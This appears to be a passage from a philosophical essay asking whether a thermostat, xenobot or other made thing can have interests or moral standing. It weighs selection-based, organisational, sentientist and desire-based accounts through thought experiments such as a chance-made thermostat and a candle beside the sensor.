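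González de Prado and Saborido (2023) try to connect selection with self-maintenance by arguing that an organism carries out a kind of selection when it regulates itself. They conclude that people who accept the selected-effect account should recognise regulation, as well as natural selection, as a source of purposes. An organism without ancestors could then have purposes if it regulated itself, which might give Arto interests without relying on its designers or Holm's definition.

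Their proposal concerns biological regulation, and extending it to feedback in general would be risky. A thermostat also regulates, switching the heater on or off according to the effect on its sensor. If that counted as selection, maintaining 20 °C would be the thermostat's own purpose. A supporter of the organisational account could prevent this by counting only regulation that helps to maintain the regulator. But the thermostat in the hut would still qualify on freezing nights, when the heat helps to maintain it, unless the account also required a regulator to make its own parts.

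## The view that only beings with minds count

The thermostat that rebuilds itself from scrap meets every condition of the organisational account, but many philosophers would still deny it moral standing, because nothing matters to it. They think it makes no difference who set its target or whether it repairs itself. A room stuck at 16 °C is bad for the tenant, who shivers, but the thermostat doesn't mind. These philosophers disagree about what minding requires. Some say pleasure and pain, others say conscious experience of any kind, and a few say it requires only desire, which may not have to be conscious.

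### Mere things

Joel Feinberg gave an early statement of the view in his 1974 essay "The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations". He argued that a mere thing has no good of its own, however much people value it, because interests must somehow be made out of wants or strivings, and a mere thing has none. He counted unconscious aims and even directions of growth as strivings, so an oak and perhaps a thermostat might have interests. But he excluded plants because they have no conscious wants and cannot know satisfaction or frustration, and the same is true of a thermostat.

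Peter Singer set a similar test in *Animal Liberation* (1975). In *Sentience and Moral Status*, David Chalmers quotes Singer's claim that the capacity for suffering and enjoyment "is a prerequisite for having interests at all". Philosophers call this capacity sentience, though some use the word for consciousness in general.

Singer's view was harder to defend when he also thought that a being's life goes well if the being gets what it wants. Andreas Mogensen (2024) points out in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness* that it is far from obvious that a being has to be conscious for its desires to be satisfied. Singer has since become a hedonist, and a hedonist can dismiss the thermostat quickly because it feels no discomfort in a cold room. Anyone who thinks that getting what you want is good for you, whether or not you enjoy it, has to explain why the thermostat doesn't want 20 °C, or why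 its wanting doesn't count.

### Working well and having a good life

In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard separates two senses of "good for". Something is functionally good for an object if it helps the object work well, as a whetstone does for a blade and tar does for a boat. A final good is something worth having or achieving for its own sake. She thinks that animals have a final good because they experience what helps or harms them as good or bad and act accordingly. Dust is bad for a thermostat only in the functional sense.

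Korsgaard doesn't exclude things merely for being artefacts. She has written that if we invented a conscious machine whose good and bad feelings guided it towards its own functional good, it would be an animal by her definition. If the cold that jams the self-rebuilding thermostat's tools also felt bad to it, and that feeling led it to turn up the heat, Korsgaard would apparently have to count it as an animal.

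Korsgaard also says that animals maintain themselves, but it is less clear why that should matter once feeling is present. If an ordinary thermostat were in agony whenever its reading fell below the set point, it would be cruel to leave the window open, even though the pain would do nothing to keep the device in existence and the device would make none of its own parts. Korsgaard argues that a human being whose reason is undeveloped or damaged is still a rational creature, because human beings are made to function partly by reasoning. Similarly, one could say that an animal unable to maintain itself is still the sort of creature that does, but this wouldn't cover the thermostat. Nobody built it to maintain itself, so if it has standing, that is because it feels.

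### Wanting without feeling

Shelly Kagan and Gwen Bradford have argued that a being may have interests without being conscious. They start from the claim that getting what you want is good for you. You can also want something without being conscious of it. Mogensen, for instance, wants a holiday in the Seychelles, though he thinks of it only now and then. If a being could have such wants without ever being conscious of anything, things could still go well or badly for it.

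Carl Shulman, who writes about the future of AI, takes a similar approach to AI systems. In *Carl Shulman on the moral status of current and future AI systems*, Robert Long observes that Shulman asks whether these systems have desires and preferences, and plays down whether they are conscious. As a bare minimum of respect, Shulman suggests that we shouldn't make AI systems work when they would prefer not to, or create ones that wish they had never existed. Neither rule protects a thermostat, because its only target is a temperature, so it can't prefer not to work or wish it had never existed.

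A thermostat might still want the room to be at 20 °C. Many analytic philosophers hold that to desire something is to be in a state that, together with one's beliefs, leads one to act to bring it about. Mogensen, who calls this behavioural desire, accepts that it needs no consciousness but doubts that satisfying it benefits anyone. Companies seem to have desires of this kind, yet he points out that we do not feel sympathy for a company such as Samsung.

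He also has an argument that doesn't depend on companies. Suppose you leave the last slice of pizza because you don't want to be the person who takes it. In the behavioural sense you did what you most wanted, so by this theory you gave up nothing, although you plainly sacrificed your own interest to good manners. L. W. Sumner and Chris Heathwood conclude that a different kind of wanting matters for well-being, one that involves finding the prospect appealing or looking forward to it. Mogensen calls this attitudinal desire and interprets it as a positive affective state towards the thing desired, or at least a disposition to have one. Affective states are emotions, moods, and sensations such as itches and pains.

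### Five tests for a thermostat

The condition Mogensen himself defends is affect. He also mentions restrictions that other philosophers place on the desires whose satisfaction is good for someone, and theories of emotion that would add a requirement about the body. Combining these with the behavioural account gives a demanding set of conditions:

1. The thermostat is in a state that, together with its beliefs, leads it to act so as to reach its target.
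2. It wants the target for its own sake.
3. What it wants essentially involves itself.
4. It has a positive affective state towards the target, or a disposition to have one.
5. It monitors the state of its own body.

It is doubtful that a thermostat meets the first condition. It switches the heater on when its reading falls to 19.5 °C, but it has nothing like the belief that this will warm the room. If an electrician has wired it to an air conditioner, it will go on cooling a cold room all night. It meets the second condition almost by default, because nothing in it represents a further end, such as comfort, that a temperature of 20 °C would serve.

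Whether a thermostat meets the third condition depends on what its target is. If the target is for the room to be at 20 °C, the thermostat fails, because the room could be at that temperature without any thermostat, so the target doesn't involve the thermostat itself. If the target is for its own sensor to read 20 °C, it passes, but then someone could meet the target by holding a warm mug against the thermostat while the room stayed at 16 °C.

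Affect is what simple artefacts most clearly lack. Mogensen describes experiments on fruit flies that suggest what simple affect might look like. When researchers repeatedly simulated a predator passing overhead, the flies moved and hopped more with each pass, and took tens of seconds to calm down afterwards. The number of passes also influenced whether starved flies stayed at a patch of food. In a separate study, diazepam, which reduces anxiety in people, made flies more willing to explore open spaces they usually avoid.

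A thermostat shows almost none of these signs of emotion. It responds to a room at 10 °C exactly as it does to one at 19 °C, and it makes no other decisions that its state could influence. Its response persists a little, since the heater stays on after the room passes 19.5 °C, but it stops abruptly at 20.5 °C. Some better controllers come closer because they add up past errors and supply more heat the longer a room has been cold, but it would be odd to call them anxious. Persistence and gradation are evidence of emotion in an animal that we have other reasons to think might have emotions, but they seem to be much weaker evidence in a heating system.

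The fifth condition is the most disputed. On the philosopher Jesse Prinz's theory, an emotion registers changes in the body, such as a faster heartbeat, and so tracks things like danger or loss. A thermostat measures the room, not itself, although one that warns of a low battery does monitor itself in a small way. Mogensen uses the requirement to cast doubt on emotion in language models that have no body, but he allows that it may apply only to biological minds.

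### Whether unfelt emotion would be enough

None of the five conditions mentions consciousness. Mogensen thinks that emotions may occur without being felt, though many people would say that affect requires consciousness. The driver of an out-of-control car may be attending only to the road, and realise how frightened she was only when she sees how far her nails have dug into the steering wheel. In experiments, Kent Berridge and Piotr Winkielman showed thirsty subjects happy or angry faces too briefly for them to notice. The faces affected how much of a drink the subjects poured and drank, but not how they said they felt.

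These cases are suggestive at best, since the subjects may have had feelings too slight or brief to report. Zershaaneh Qureshi, interviewing Mogensen for 80,000 Hours, also objected that the examples show unfelt emotions only in beings that are otherwise conscious. Mogensen agreed that one could accept the examples and still deny that a being with no capacity for consciousness could have emotions.

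To test whether unfelt emotion would matter morally, Mogensen borrows a case from Kagan. Robots on a distant planet make art, form friendships and raise families, but according to our best science they are not conscious. A scientist catches a small one and is about to cut it open when its mother arrives and begs him to stop. Kagan thinks it would obviously be wrong to go on, and concludes that having preferences about oneself and acting on them is enough for moral standing. Mogensen agrees that it would be wrong but thinks we are responding to the mother's desperation, because companies also act on preferences and breaking one up doesn't trouble us in the same way. He gives the case only limited weight, since it is hard to imagine desperation without imagining that somebody feels it.

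A thermostat doesn't plead when someone unscrews it, and it has no preferences about itself, so it lacks the features that Kagan and Mogensen find compelling. In the 80,000 Hours interview, given after the paper, Mogensen says he doesn't quite accept the simple argument from having desires to having moral standing. He also finds it intuitive, though he isn't sure, that the interests of a being without consciousness would count for little against those of a conscious one.

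### Kammerer's scale of desires

Mogensen looks for a condition that separates the desires that matter from those that don't. François Kammerer (2022), in *Ethics Without Sentience*, thinks we shouldn't expect a sharp line. We are sure that pain is bad, he says, because it seems obvious when we attend to our own. But if the mind is entirely physical, he argues, consciousness either doesn't exist or is very different from how it seems, so we shouldn't put much trust in what we seem to learn from it about value. He suggests basing ethics on something like desire, which we can define by what it does. On this view, an animal's pain is bad because the animal wants it to stop.

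Kammerer arranges desires on a scale with many dimensions. At the bottom, a creature values some state of affairs positively or negatively and detects it through a very basic sense. On some views, even bacteria can do this. The highest desires are close to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called caring. A gardener who cares about her roses wants them to flourish in their own way, and wants to keep wanting this. Kammerer thinks states like hers matter more than the most basic desires.

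A thermostat can sense temperature in a very basic way, so whether it reaches the bottom of the scale depends on whether keeping a room at 20 °C counts as valuing that temperature. If it does, Kammerer's view begins to resemble Tomasik's, which gives the device a tiny moral weight. One could avoid this by requiring desires to have more structure, so that dogs have them and bacteria don't. But it is hard to say what structure would be enough without choosing it to get that result.

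Kammerer values desires because when a creature desires something, the thing starts to matter to it. This is plausible for a dog waiting at a door, but applying it to a thermostat assumes the point in dispute. Perhaps we are also so sure that frustrated desires are bad because frustration feels bad, in which case Kammerer's doubts about introspection would apply to the value of desires too. He replies that our reasons for valuing desires survive if we remove every reference to feeling from the concept of desire. But the more thoroughly we do this, the less clear it is why satisfying a desire should be good for anyone. Leonard Dung has defended the importance of sentience against Kammerer, who claims in *Sentientism Still Under Threat* to find three flaws in the defence.

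### Preferences that nothing attends to

Another way to exclude the thermostat is to grant that it has a preference but argue that the preference has no strength. On this argument, a preference is strong to the extent that it tends to capture your attention when it is at stake. You may not have thought about staying alive this morning, but if a lorry swerved towards you, you would think of little else. The preferences of a system without attention therefore have zero strength, and even a billion of them would add up to zero. The argument then uses Michael Graziano's theory that awareness is the brain's simplified model of its own attention. If controlling attention requires such a model, and the model is awareness, then only conscious beings have preferences of any strength.

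The argument gives a plausible result for the thermostat, which has only one input and so no others to turn away from. It also works quite well for the frightened driver. She pays no attention to her fear, but her wish not to crash takes up all her attention, so the wish is strong even if she doesn't feel afraid.

The argument depends heavily on using attention to measure how strong a preference is. We could also measure a preference by what a being would give up to satisfy it. A hungry fly that leaves its food to escape a predator shows a strong preference for safety, whether or not it is aware of anything. By this measure the thermostat still has no strong preferences, since it has nothing to give up, but other unconscious beings could have them. An artificial mind that could deal with everything at once would never need to ration its attention, and it would be strange if its preferences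 counted for nothing because it was so capable. A defender can reply that a mind unable to focus lacks a useful ability, and that advanced systems would probably develop it. That would make the case less likely to arise, but we would still need to decide what to think if it did.

The link with consciousness is also weaker than it looks. Suppose a large building has a controller that reads a thousand sensors but can process only ten at a time. It gives priority to the rooms furthest from their targets, and it uses a simple record of the rooms it is dealing with to decide which to process next. This record is a crude model of the controller's own attention. Either the controller is slightly conscious, which few people would accept, or awareness requires more than such a model. If awareness requires more, a preference could have some strength in a system that was not conscious, and the argument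 would exclude ordinary thermostats but not the controller.

### What it might be like to be a thermostat

Almost everyone in this debate assumes that thermostats have no experiences, but Chalmers has been less sure. His *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"* responds to Lloyd's proposal that a simple artificial neural network could serve as a model of consciousness. Chalmers asks, half in jest, why a thermostat could not serve as one too, since it also transforms an input into an output and distinguishes hot from cold.

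Chalmers argues that it is hard to find a requirement for consciousness that a thermostat fails and a dog meets. Being able to report an experience is too strict a requirement, since dogs can't. Being able to think about one's experiences may also be too strict, because a dog might see without reflecting on seeing. Complexity matters only for what it makes possible, and nobody has identified what that is. In human colour vision, the most essential feature seems to be that the system makes certain distinctions and uses them to control behaviour, which even a very simple system might do. Chalmers concludes that it is "just possible" that there is something it is like to be a thermostat, and adds that nothing in the workings of such a device explains why there should be.

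Chalmers returned to the idea in his book *The Conscious Mind* (1996). According to *Consciousness as a Biological Phenomenon*, he considered a scale running from fish through slugs and neural networks to thermostats, asked where consciousness should "wink out", and thought it as natural to say that it never does as to give any other answer. The same paper argues that consciousness is an adaptation to the problems of living, so we can't infer that most non-living things might have it. They could still have it, just as aeroplanes have wings, which are also an adaptation. But engineers gave aeroplanes wings on purpose, and nobody has tried to give a thermostat experiences. Chalmers's argument isn't strong either, because failing to find where consciousness stops doesn't show that it never stops.

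Even if a thermostat had experiences, as Chalmers suggests it might, it wouldn't think, learn or want anything. To explore whether bare experience would give it moral standing, he imagines "philosophical Vulcans", who are conscious and have projects such as advancing science but never feel pleasure, pain or any emotion. He thinks it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour's drive, and concludes that standing can't require pleasure or pain. Mogensen shares the intuition but doesn't think consciousness alone explains it, since Vulcans also think, reflect and pursue goals.

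A better comparison for the thermostat is a creature fixed to the sea floor that occasionally experiences brightness and nothing else. Declan Smithies judges that it clearly has no moral standing, because we cannot make its life go better or worse. Mogensen is inclined to think it has no more claim on us than an otherwise identical organism that experiences nothing. Chalmers leans slightly towards giving the creature partial standing but says he may be wrong.

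Suppose a thermostat has a faint experience of warmth at 20 °C and of cold at 16 °C, and neither is pleasant or unpleasant. Closing the window would change its experience without improving it. If Chalmers is right about the creature on the sea floor, the stranger in the abandoned house might have some reason not to smash the thermostat, since that would end its experiences. He would have no reason to help it reach its set point. Any reason he had to spare the thermostat would apply equally to a thermometer with the same experiences, even though a thermometer has no set point.

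Chalmers is also inclined to think that "zombies", beings that behave like us but have no experiences, don't matter morally. But he says that even a one-in-a-thousand chance that they matter as much as chickens would make it reasonable to save a thousand zombies over one chicken. By the same reasoning, it would be reasonable to save a billion thermostats over one chicken if there were only a one-in-a-billion chance that thermostats matter as much as chickens. But zombies might have intelligence, rationality and agency, which could matter without consciousness. A thermostat with bare experience would have none of these, so there is little reason to think it would matter as much as a chicken, even if it had moral standing.

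## Whether a goal's origin decides whose goal it is

Sentientists can ignore where a thermostat's goal came from, because they hold that nothing is good or bad for a mindless thing. The other positions disagree about whether origin matters. Taylor held that a machine's goals belong to people because they come from people. Basl and Sandler replied that a thing's goal can come from someone else and still be its own, citing examples such as children, dogs and bacteria. These examples refute one version of Taylor's claim, though probably not the version that matters most for thermostats.

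### Two senses of "derivative"

Basl and Sandler distinguish two things Taylor might have meant by "derivative". The first concerns explanation, since we can't explain why a clock's gears are arranged as they are without mentioning a clockmaker who wanted to tell the time accurately. The second concerns use, since clocks exist only because people want to use them. A thermostat's goal is derivative in both senses, because engineers intended the device to hold a room near the set point and somebody wanted a warm room.

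Basl and Sandler point out that the goals of organisms are derivative in the explanatory sense too. Poison ivy makes toxins because they discouraged animals from eating its ancestors, so the explanation has to include those animals. Sometimes it even has to include intentions, as with dogs, which are the way they are partly because of what early humans wanted from them. A follower of Taylor could answer that clockmakers have a goal in mind for the clock, whereas a deer has no goal in mind for poison ivy. Basl and Sandler accept this difference, but they think it is a mistake to infer from it that the clock's goal isn't its own, because the question of why a thing has a goal is separate from the question of whose goal it is, and the two can have different answers.

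The table shows what each of the five positions implies about whether things can go well or badly for something in its own right. Some entries are inferences, since nobody has discussed every case.

| | Goals belong to whoever benefits | Selection gives a thing its goals | Any internal goal structure counts | Self-maintenance gives interests | Only minds count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child steered towards music | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
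| Sheep bred for wool | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Engineered minimal organism | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes | No |
| Xenobot (a machine of living cells) | Probably | Yes | Probably | Probably | Probably not |
| Flower produced by chance | Probably | No | Probably | Yes | No |
| Thermostat produced by chance | No reason to think so | No | Yes | No | No |
| Thermostat after human extinction | No reason to think so | Yes | Yes | No | No |

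Everyone agrees about the child and the sheep, so those cases can rule out a careless idea of ownership but can't show which of the five positions is right. The flower and the two thermostats are more useful for that.

### The child who wants to be a musician

Basl and Sandler imagine a world in which parents can use genes and upbringing to predispose their children to particular careers. One couple chooses music, and their daughter grows up wanting very much to be a musician and works hard at it. A full explanation of her goal has to mention her parents, but it is still her goal.

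This defeats the idea that a goal belongs to whoever caused it. Moosavi accepts that, because her claim is about constitutive dependence, which concerns what makes something a goal at all. The parents caused the daughter's wish to become a musician, but her wanting it makes it her goal. She would still have that goal if they changed their minds and begged her to study law. It is much less clear that the thermostat's 20 °C setting would still be a goal if everyone stopped caring how warm the house was.

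A thermostat doesn't want anything in the way the daughter does, so something else has to make 20 °C its goal. For Basl and Sandler, this is the history of selection. The maker chose the parts because they would keep a room near the set point. But that history also explains how the device came to have the goal. In the daughter's case, we can separate where the goal came from, which her parents' plans explain, from whose goal it is, which her own desire settles. In the thermostat's case, on Basl and Sandler's theory, the same fact answers both questions, and it is a fact about what people chose for their own ends. The charge that Taylor confused the two questions is therefore much weaker for artefacts than for children.

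Basl and Sandler could reply that something can belong to a thing even if it consists entirely in what people do. A ship's name belongs to the ship, even though the ship has that name only because people use it. Perhaps 20 °C is the thermostat's own goal in the same way. This seems right, so constitutive dependence doesn't rule out every kind of ownership. But a ship doesn't benefit when people get its name right. If a thermostat has its goal only in the way a ship has its name, we still have no reason to think that reaching 20 °C benefits the thermostat.

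### Dogs, sheep and blueberry bushes

The other sense of "derivative" concerns things that people make for their own use. People bred some dogs to catch rats and others to herd sheep, but a broken leg is bad for the dog as well as making it less useful. Because dogs have minds, Basl and Sandler also give a plant as an example. People bred blueberry bushes to produce more and tastier fruit. In alkaline soil, a bush grows more slowly and is less hardy and more prone to disease, which they say is bad for the bush as well as for the grower. In his own paper, Basl says that a drought would be bad for a field of corn even if the farmer had abandoned it.

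Moosavi replies that such cases involve two sets of ends. A Merino sheep's end of producing wool is derivative, but its ends of maintaining itself, developing and reproducing don't depend on us. Its heart and legs have functions that have nothing to do with textiles. So a broken leg is bad for the sheep, but this doesn't show that the derivative end gives it any interests.

One way to check this is to remove the derivative end. Suppose nobody ever wants wool again. The sheep no longer has the end of supplying it, but a broken leg is as bad for the sheep as before. The same is true of the blueberry bush if people lose their taste for blueberries. If nobody wanted warm rooms, it would be hard to name any end the thermostat still had.

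A better test would be a case where the two sets of ends conflict. Suppose a breeder selects for fleeces so heavy that ewes struggle to get up after rolling onto their backs. One ewe is born with a light fleece. The breeder is disappointed, but it seems wrong to say the light fleece is bad for the ewe. On Basl and Sandler's account, it apparently is bad for her in one respect, because the breeder selected her ancestors for heavy fleeces. Basl could say that her survival takes priority, as he might say of McShane's plant, which loses too much water when the climate turns dry. But that implies that the ewe loses something by having a light fleece, even if she gains more, and it is hard to see what she loses.

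Basl and Sandler accept something similar. In 1976, Boorse described a man who kicks a barking dog and breaks its leg because he wants it to suffer. Boorse thought that theories like Basl and Sandler's would make causing pain the function of the fracture. Basl and Sandler deny this, arguing that an intention plus an action isn't always enough to give something a function. Propping a door open with a laptop, for example, doesn't make holding doors open the laptop's function. But they think that if researchers broke the legs of a group of dogs to scan their brains while they were in pain, it would be plausible that the purpose of each fracture was to cause pain.

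That purpose belongs to the researchers. Nobody would say that a dog is better off if its fracture hurts as much as they intended. So people can give part of an animal's body a purpose that isn't the animal's own, just as Taylor said that machines' purposes are not their own. Basl and Sandler could reasonably answer that the fracture is an injury, not part of how the dog is organised. But the dog has an organisation apart from what the researchers did to it, whereas people put every part of a thermostat where it is for their own purposes.

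### Organisms that people design

Basl and Sandler also consider an organism whose genome engineers have cut down to the genes it needs to survive, repair itself and reproduce. Withdrawing its nutrients makes it less able to do these things. They think this is enough to say that doing so is bad for the organism, and they see no reason why it would matter whether the selection was natural or artificial. Only Varner, who required natural selection, and sentientists, who require a mind, have to disagree.

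The synthetic organism is a stronger case than the sheep because people made all of it, but the case still concerns causal dependence. The engineers intended the organism to survive, so its survival may be partly a derivative end. Moosavi thinks that synthetic organisms, like natural ones, have ends whose status doesn't depend on us, so survival would remain an end if the engineers lost interest. She says this is "easy to see". Many biocentrists would agree, but sentientists would not, and the claim that functions presuppose a beneficiary doesn't by itself show that a mindless organism can be a beneficiary.

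Xenobots are real machines that are arguably also organisms. As Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj describe it, a computer generates designs for tiny machines, scores them on how well they perform certain tasks and refines the best. Researchers then build the resulting designs from stem cells from embryos of the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*. In 2021 the researchers reported xenobots that moved in water in various ways, healed after damage and behaved as groups. A later version could replicate itself.

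Besides the conditions of being an individual, being alive and having biological goals, Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj mention the stricter condition that a thing be natural and have come into existence without human intervention. A xenobot fails this condition. They think its abilities should matter more than its origin, and conclude that it is wrong, without a justification, to stop a xenobot from moving, healing or replicating.

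The positions give different reasons for including the xenobot. If selection gives a thing its goals, the xenobot's goal is to perform whatever tasks the computer scored. If healing wasn't one of those tasks, it is hard to call healing a goal of the xenobot as a whole, even though natural selection favoured it in the frogs that the cells came from. If a thing's goals are instead the ones that benefit it, healing seems to qualify, whereas the scored tasks serve the researchers. Healing also counts in the xenobot's favour on the organisational account, but that account requires a system to produce and maintain its own parts, and repairing some damage may not be enough.

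None of this does much to strengthen the case for the thermostat, because a thermostat doesn't heal. Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj make an argument that would. They admit that xenobots may not count as alive, and suggest that we could first grant them moral consideration as physical things that exist in the environment, and then take account of everything they can do. A thermostat is a physical thing too, so by this reasoning we might have to consider its switching. But then it would qualify for moral consideration whether or not it had a goal, and it wouldn't matter whose goal 20 °C was.

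### The flower produced by chance

Basl and Sandler can't say that origin is irrelevant, because on their account a thing without a history of selection has no goals. Their chance-made flower makes nectar, attracts pollinators and absorbs carbon dioxide just as its ordinary twin does, but only the twin does these things in order to survive and reproduce, and only the twin has a good of its own. This contradicts a principle that they call Weak Equivalence:

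- If two things are intrinsically identical, then either both have a good of their own or neither does.

They also reject Strong Equivalence, which adds that the same things must be good for both. Suppose a wild bacterium gives off a chemical as waste, and engineers build an identical bacterium because the chemical is a useful medicine. Producing the chemical is an end of the engineered bacterium but not of the wild one. A mutation that stopped production would then be bad for the engineered bacterium in a way that it wouldn't be for the wild one.

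Basl and Sandler admit that both principles are intuitive, but they give them up to keep the selected-effect account. They also say that their conclusion about artefacts depends on selection being the only source of goals in mindless things. Holm's alternative, the organisational account, implies that a chance flower needs water as much as any other flower. Anyone who finds Holm's account plausible has less reason to accept the selected-effect account's odd result about the flower.

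Basl and Sandler therefore give origin a limited role. They hold that a mindless thing needs some history of selection to have ends, but that it makes no difference whether nature or people did the selecting. The view is consistent, but it becomes stranger if the chance flower has descendants. Suppose it sets seed, and seedlings with more nectar attract more bees and leave more offspring. On Basl's definition, later plants have ends because of what selection favoured among their ancestors. If one of them were identical to the first flower, drought would be bad for it even though drought was never bad for the first flower.

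They compare the flower with Swampman, whom the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined in 1987. Lightning destroys Davidson in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree nearby into an exact physical copy of him. Davidson argued that the copy wouldn't have thoughts or mean anything by its words, because it would lack the history that connects a person's words and thoughts with the world. Many people find this hard to believe, and it is even harder to believe that a burn wouldn't be bad for Swampman if he could feel it.

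Basl allows that a dog produced by chance would have psychological interests. On his view, then, origin decides whether a thing has interests only if the thing has no mind. Swampman, a human duplicate produced by chance, doesn't refute this. His pain would explain why burning him is bad for him, while a flower produced by chance feels nothing that could explain why drought is bad for it. But the case does make it harder to treat history as a general requirement for having a good of one's own.

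### The thermostat produced by chance

Basl and Sandler would agree with Moosavi that the thermostat that formed by chance in a cave has no goal, but they would say this is because nobody selected its parts, while she would say it is because the thermostat serves nobody. Suppose a village grows up in the cave and depends on the warmth. The thermostat's history hasn't changed, but it now serves people, so on Moosavi's view it may acquire the function of keeping the cave warm. On Basl and Sandler's view, the villagers would first have to do something that counts as selecting. Tomasik would say that the thermostat had a target all along and that the villagers merely share it.

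This case separates causal from constitutive dependence better than the child or the sheep does. If the thermostat had no goal until the village came to rely on it, then its relation to people gives it a goal, regardless of who made it. But those who think it already had a goal won't accept this argument.

Moosavi also needs a reason to treat the chance flower differently. She doesn't discuss such a flower, but she thinks that a tree would have goals without us, and the same should apply to a flower that nobody made. She could say that the flower's roots serve the flower, whereas keeping the cave at 20 °C does nothing for the thermostat. Tomasik could answer that it gets the thermostat what it "wants". To reject this answer, she would have to show that survival can be good for a mindless flower even though reaching a target can't be good for a mindless thermostat. On the value-based account,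 every function has a beneficiary, but the account doesn't specify what sort of thing can be one, so her reply assumes a difference between the flower and the thermostat that Tomasik disputes.

### Thermostats after human extinction

Suppose that human beings have died out, but some of their thermostats and heaters keep running on solar power for decades. This case removes the users without changing the history, so it is the reverse of the village in the cave. Basl and Sandler can say that the thermostats keep their goals, just as they say that rust would still be bad for the cars we left behind. On the organisational account, the thermostats never had goals of their own. For Moosavi, they are like the thermostat in the abandoned house, which may keep its function, but we have no reason to think that it benefits.

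The selection account is most awkward when a factory-made thermostat and a chance duplicate are in neighbouring houses. A storm breaks a window in each house, and both rooms settle at 16 °C. According to Basl and Sandler, only the factory-made thermostat is worse off, although the two are identical and nobody will ever again know or care which is which. Tomasik would say that both thermostats have unsatisfied preferences, and an organisational theorist would say that neither is worse off.

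Basl and Sandler might reply that history can distinguish identical objects. A widow's wedding ring isn't the same as a perfect copy, even if she can't tell them apart. But the ring's history matters because she cares about it, and after extinction nobody cares about the history of either thermostat. We would need another reason to think that history makes a broken window bad for one thermostat but not the other.

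### What makers owe to what they make

Even if a being's goals are its own, someone might argue that its maker owes it less than others do. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, describe a robot with a mind like ours that costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to maintain. After a couple of years, its owner would rather spend the $10 on a magazine subscription. The robot protests that it has as much right to go on existing as he does. He replies that it owes its life to him and should be thankful for the time it has had. People sometimes defend eating humanely raised beef with a similar argument, that the steer had a good life and would never have existed if the rancher hadn't planned to kill it.

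Schwitzgebel and Garza are unsure about the steer, but they reject the argument in the robot's case. They compare the robot's owner with an imagined couple, Ana and Vijay, whose son has eight happy years. On his ninth birthday, the couple decide they would rather buy a boat than keep paying for him, and they kill him painlessly. They say he has nothing to resent, because they would never have had him if they had known they would have to support him until he was eighteen. This is obviously monstrous, because having a child gives parents a responsibility that they can't cancel by ending the child's life. Schwitzgebel and Garza think making a robot with a mind like ours would create a similar responsibility. They conclude that we would probably owe such a robot more than we owe a human stranger.

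This supports Basl and Sandler's claim that a thing made for our use can still have a good of its own. But it presupposes a being that already qualifies for moral concern, since Schwitzgebel and Garza limit their argument to artificial intelligences that can reason like human beings and feel joy and suffering. They think only psychological and social properties directly affect moral status, so being artificial doesn't lower a thing's status, though lacking a mind could. They assume that we owe no substantial moral concern to ASIMO, a walking robot made by Honda, or to ELIZA, a chat program from the 1960s, because neither has any more consciousness or capacity for joy and suffering than a laptop.

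A thermostat's owner who turns off the heating to save $10 a month therefore doesn't need to justify it by saying that the device exists because of him. Making something can increase what we owe it only if we could owe it something for its own sake. Tomasik thinks we might owe a thermostat a very small amount. If he is right, a manufacturer might owe its thermostats slightly more than a stranger would, and might have a very weak reason not to sell them to people with draughty houses.

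### What would settle the point

A counterexample to the claim about constitutive dependence would be a mindless thing whose only ends consist in serving others, but which clearly has a good of its own. None of Basl and Sandler's living examples is like this. The child has desires, and the dogs, sheep, bushes and minimal organism all have ends besides the ones that people gave them. A heart grown in a laboratory for a transplant comes closer, because it is alive, feels nothing and exists only for the patient. If its supply of nutrients failed, most people would probably think this was bad for the patient but not for the heart. A biocentrist could disagree, because the heart's cells are alive and maintain themselves.

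A theory of what can benefit and why could settle the matter if it didn't rely on what we already think about thermostats. If it showed that a mindless thing benefits from surviving but not from reaching a target, Moosavi's distinction between the chance flower and the chance thermostat would no longer rest on an assumption. Basl would need it to show that past selection makes an outcome good for a thing today, and doesn't merely explain why the thing exists. Tomasik would need a theory on which reaching a target can be good for a thing that feels nothing. He would also have to show that the thermostat in the cave has one particular target, which it can miss even though nobody has ever wanted the cave to be warm.

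## Whether a goal can be read off the device alone

The thermostat that formed by chance in a cave has no maker, and it has no users until the village grows up. If it has a goal, we have to find that goal in the device and its surroundings. But several different goals fit everything a thermostat does, and each has a different condition for success. Tomasik assumes we can identify the goal this way when he asks whether opening a window violates a thermostat's preference.

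### The candle beside the sensor

In a simple thermostat, the air of the room warms a metal strip, the strip bends and opens a contact, and the heater goes off. Depending on which part of this chain we look at, we could say that the thermostat aims:

- to keep the room at 20 °C;
- to keep the sensor at 20 °C;
- to keep the contact closed when the sensor is at or below 19.5 °C and open when it is at or above 20.5 °C.

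On an ordinary evening the thermostat does all of these. Now suppose someone puts a candle on the shelf beside it, which keeps the sensor four degrees warmer than the rest of the room. The heater comes on when the room cools to 15.5 °C and goes off when it warms to 16.5 °C, so the sensor stays near 20 °C while the room stays near 16 °C.

| | Room at 20 °C | Sensor at 20 °C | Contact follows the sensor |
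|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evening | Achieved | Achieved | Achieved |
| Candle beside the sensor | Missed | Achieved | Achieved |
| Window open on a cold night | Missed | Missed | Achieved |
| Contact stuck closed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

If the thermostat's only goal is to have its contact follow its sensor, Tomasik's open window doesn't thwart that goal. The sensor is cold and the contact is closed, as the goal requires.

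When the candle warms the sensor but not the room, the choice of goal affects only whether we count the thermostat as succeeding. The contact opens and closes at the same moments whichever goal we choose. If we say that the thermostat wants a warm room, we have to add that it is mistaken about how warm the room is, but we don't have to attribute any mistake to it if we say that it wants a warm sensor.

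A device that aimed at a warm room might still do nothing about the candle heating its sensor. A woman working a boiler by hand in the cellar might want the room at 20 °C because her baby is asleep in it, but be able to see only a dial that shows the sensor's temperature. With the candle burning, she would let the room stay at 16 °C, just as the thermostat does. So would a man whose job is to keep the needle at 20. The two differ in that if someone shouted down the stairs about the candle, she would turn up the heat and he wouldn't. Nobody can tell a thermostat about the candle, so it has nothing that corresponds to this difference.

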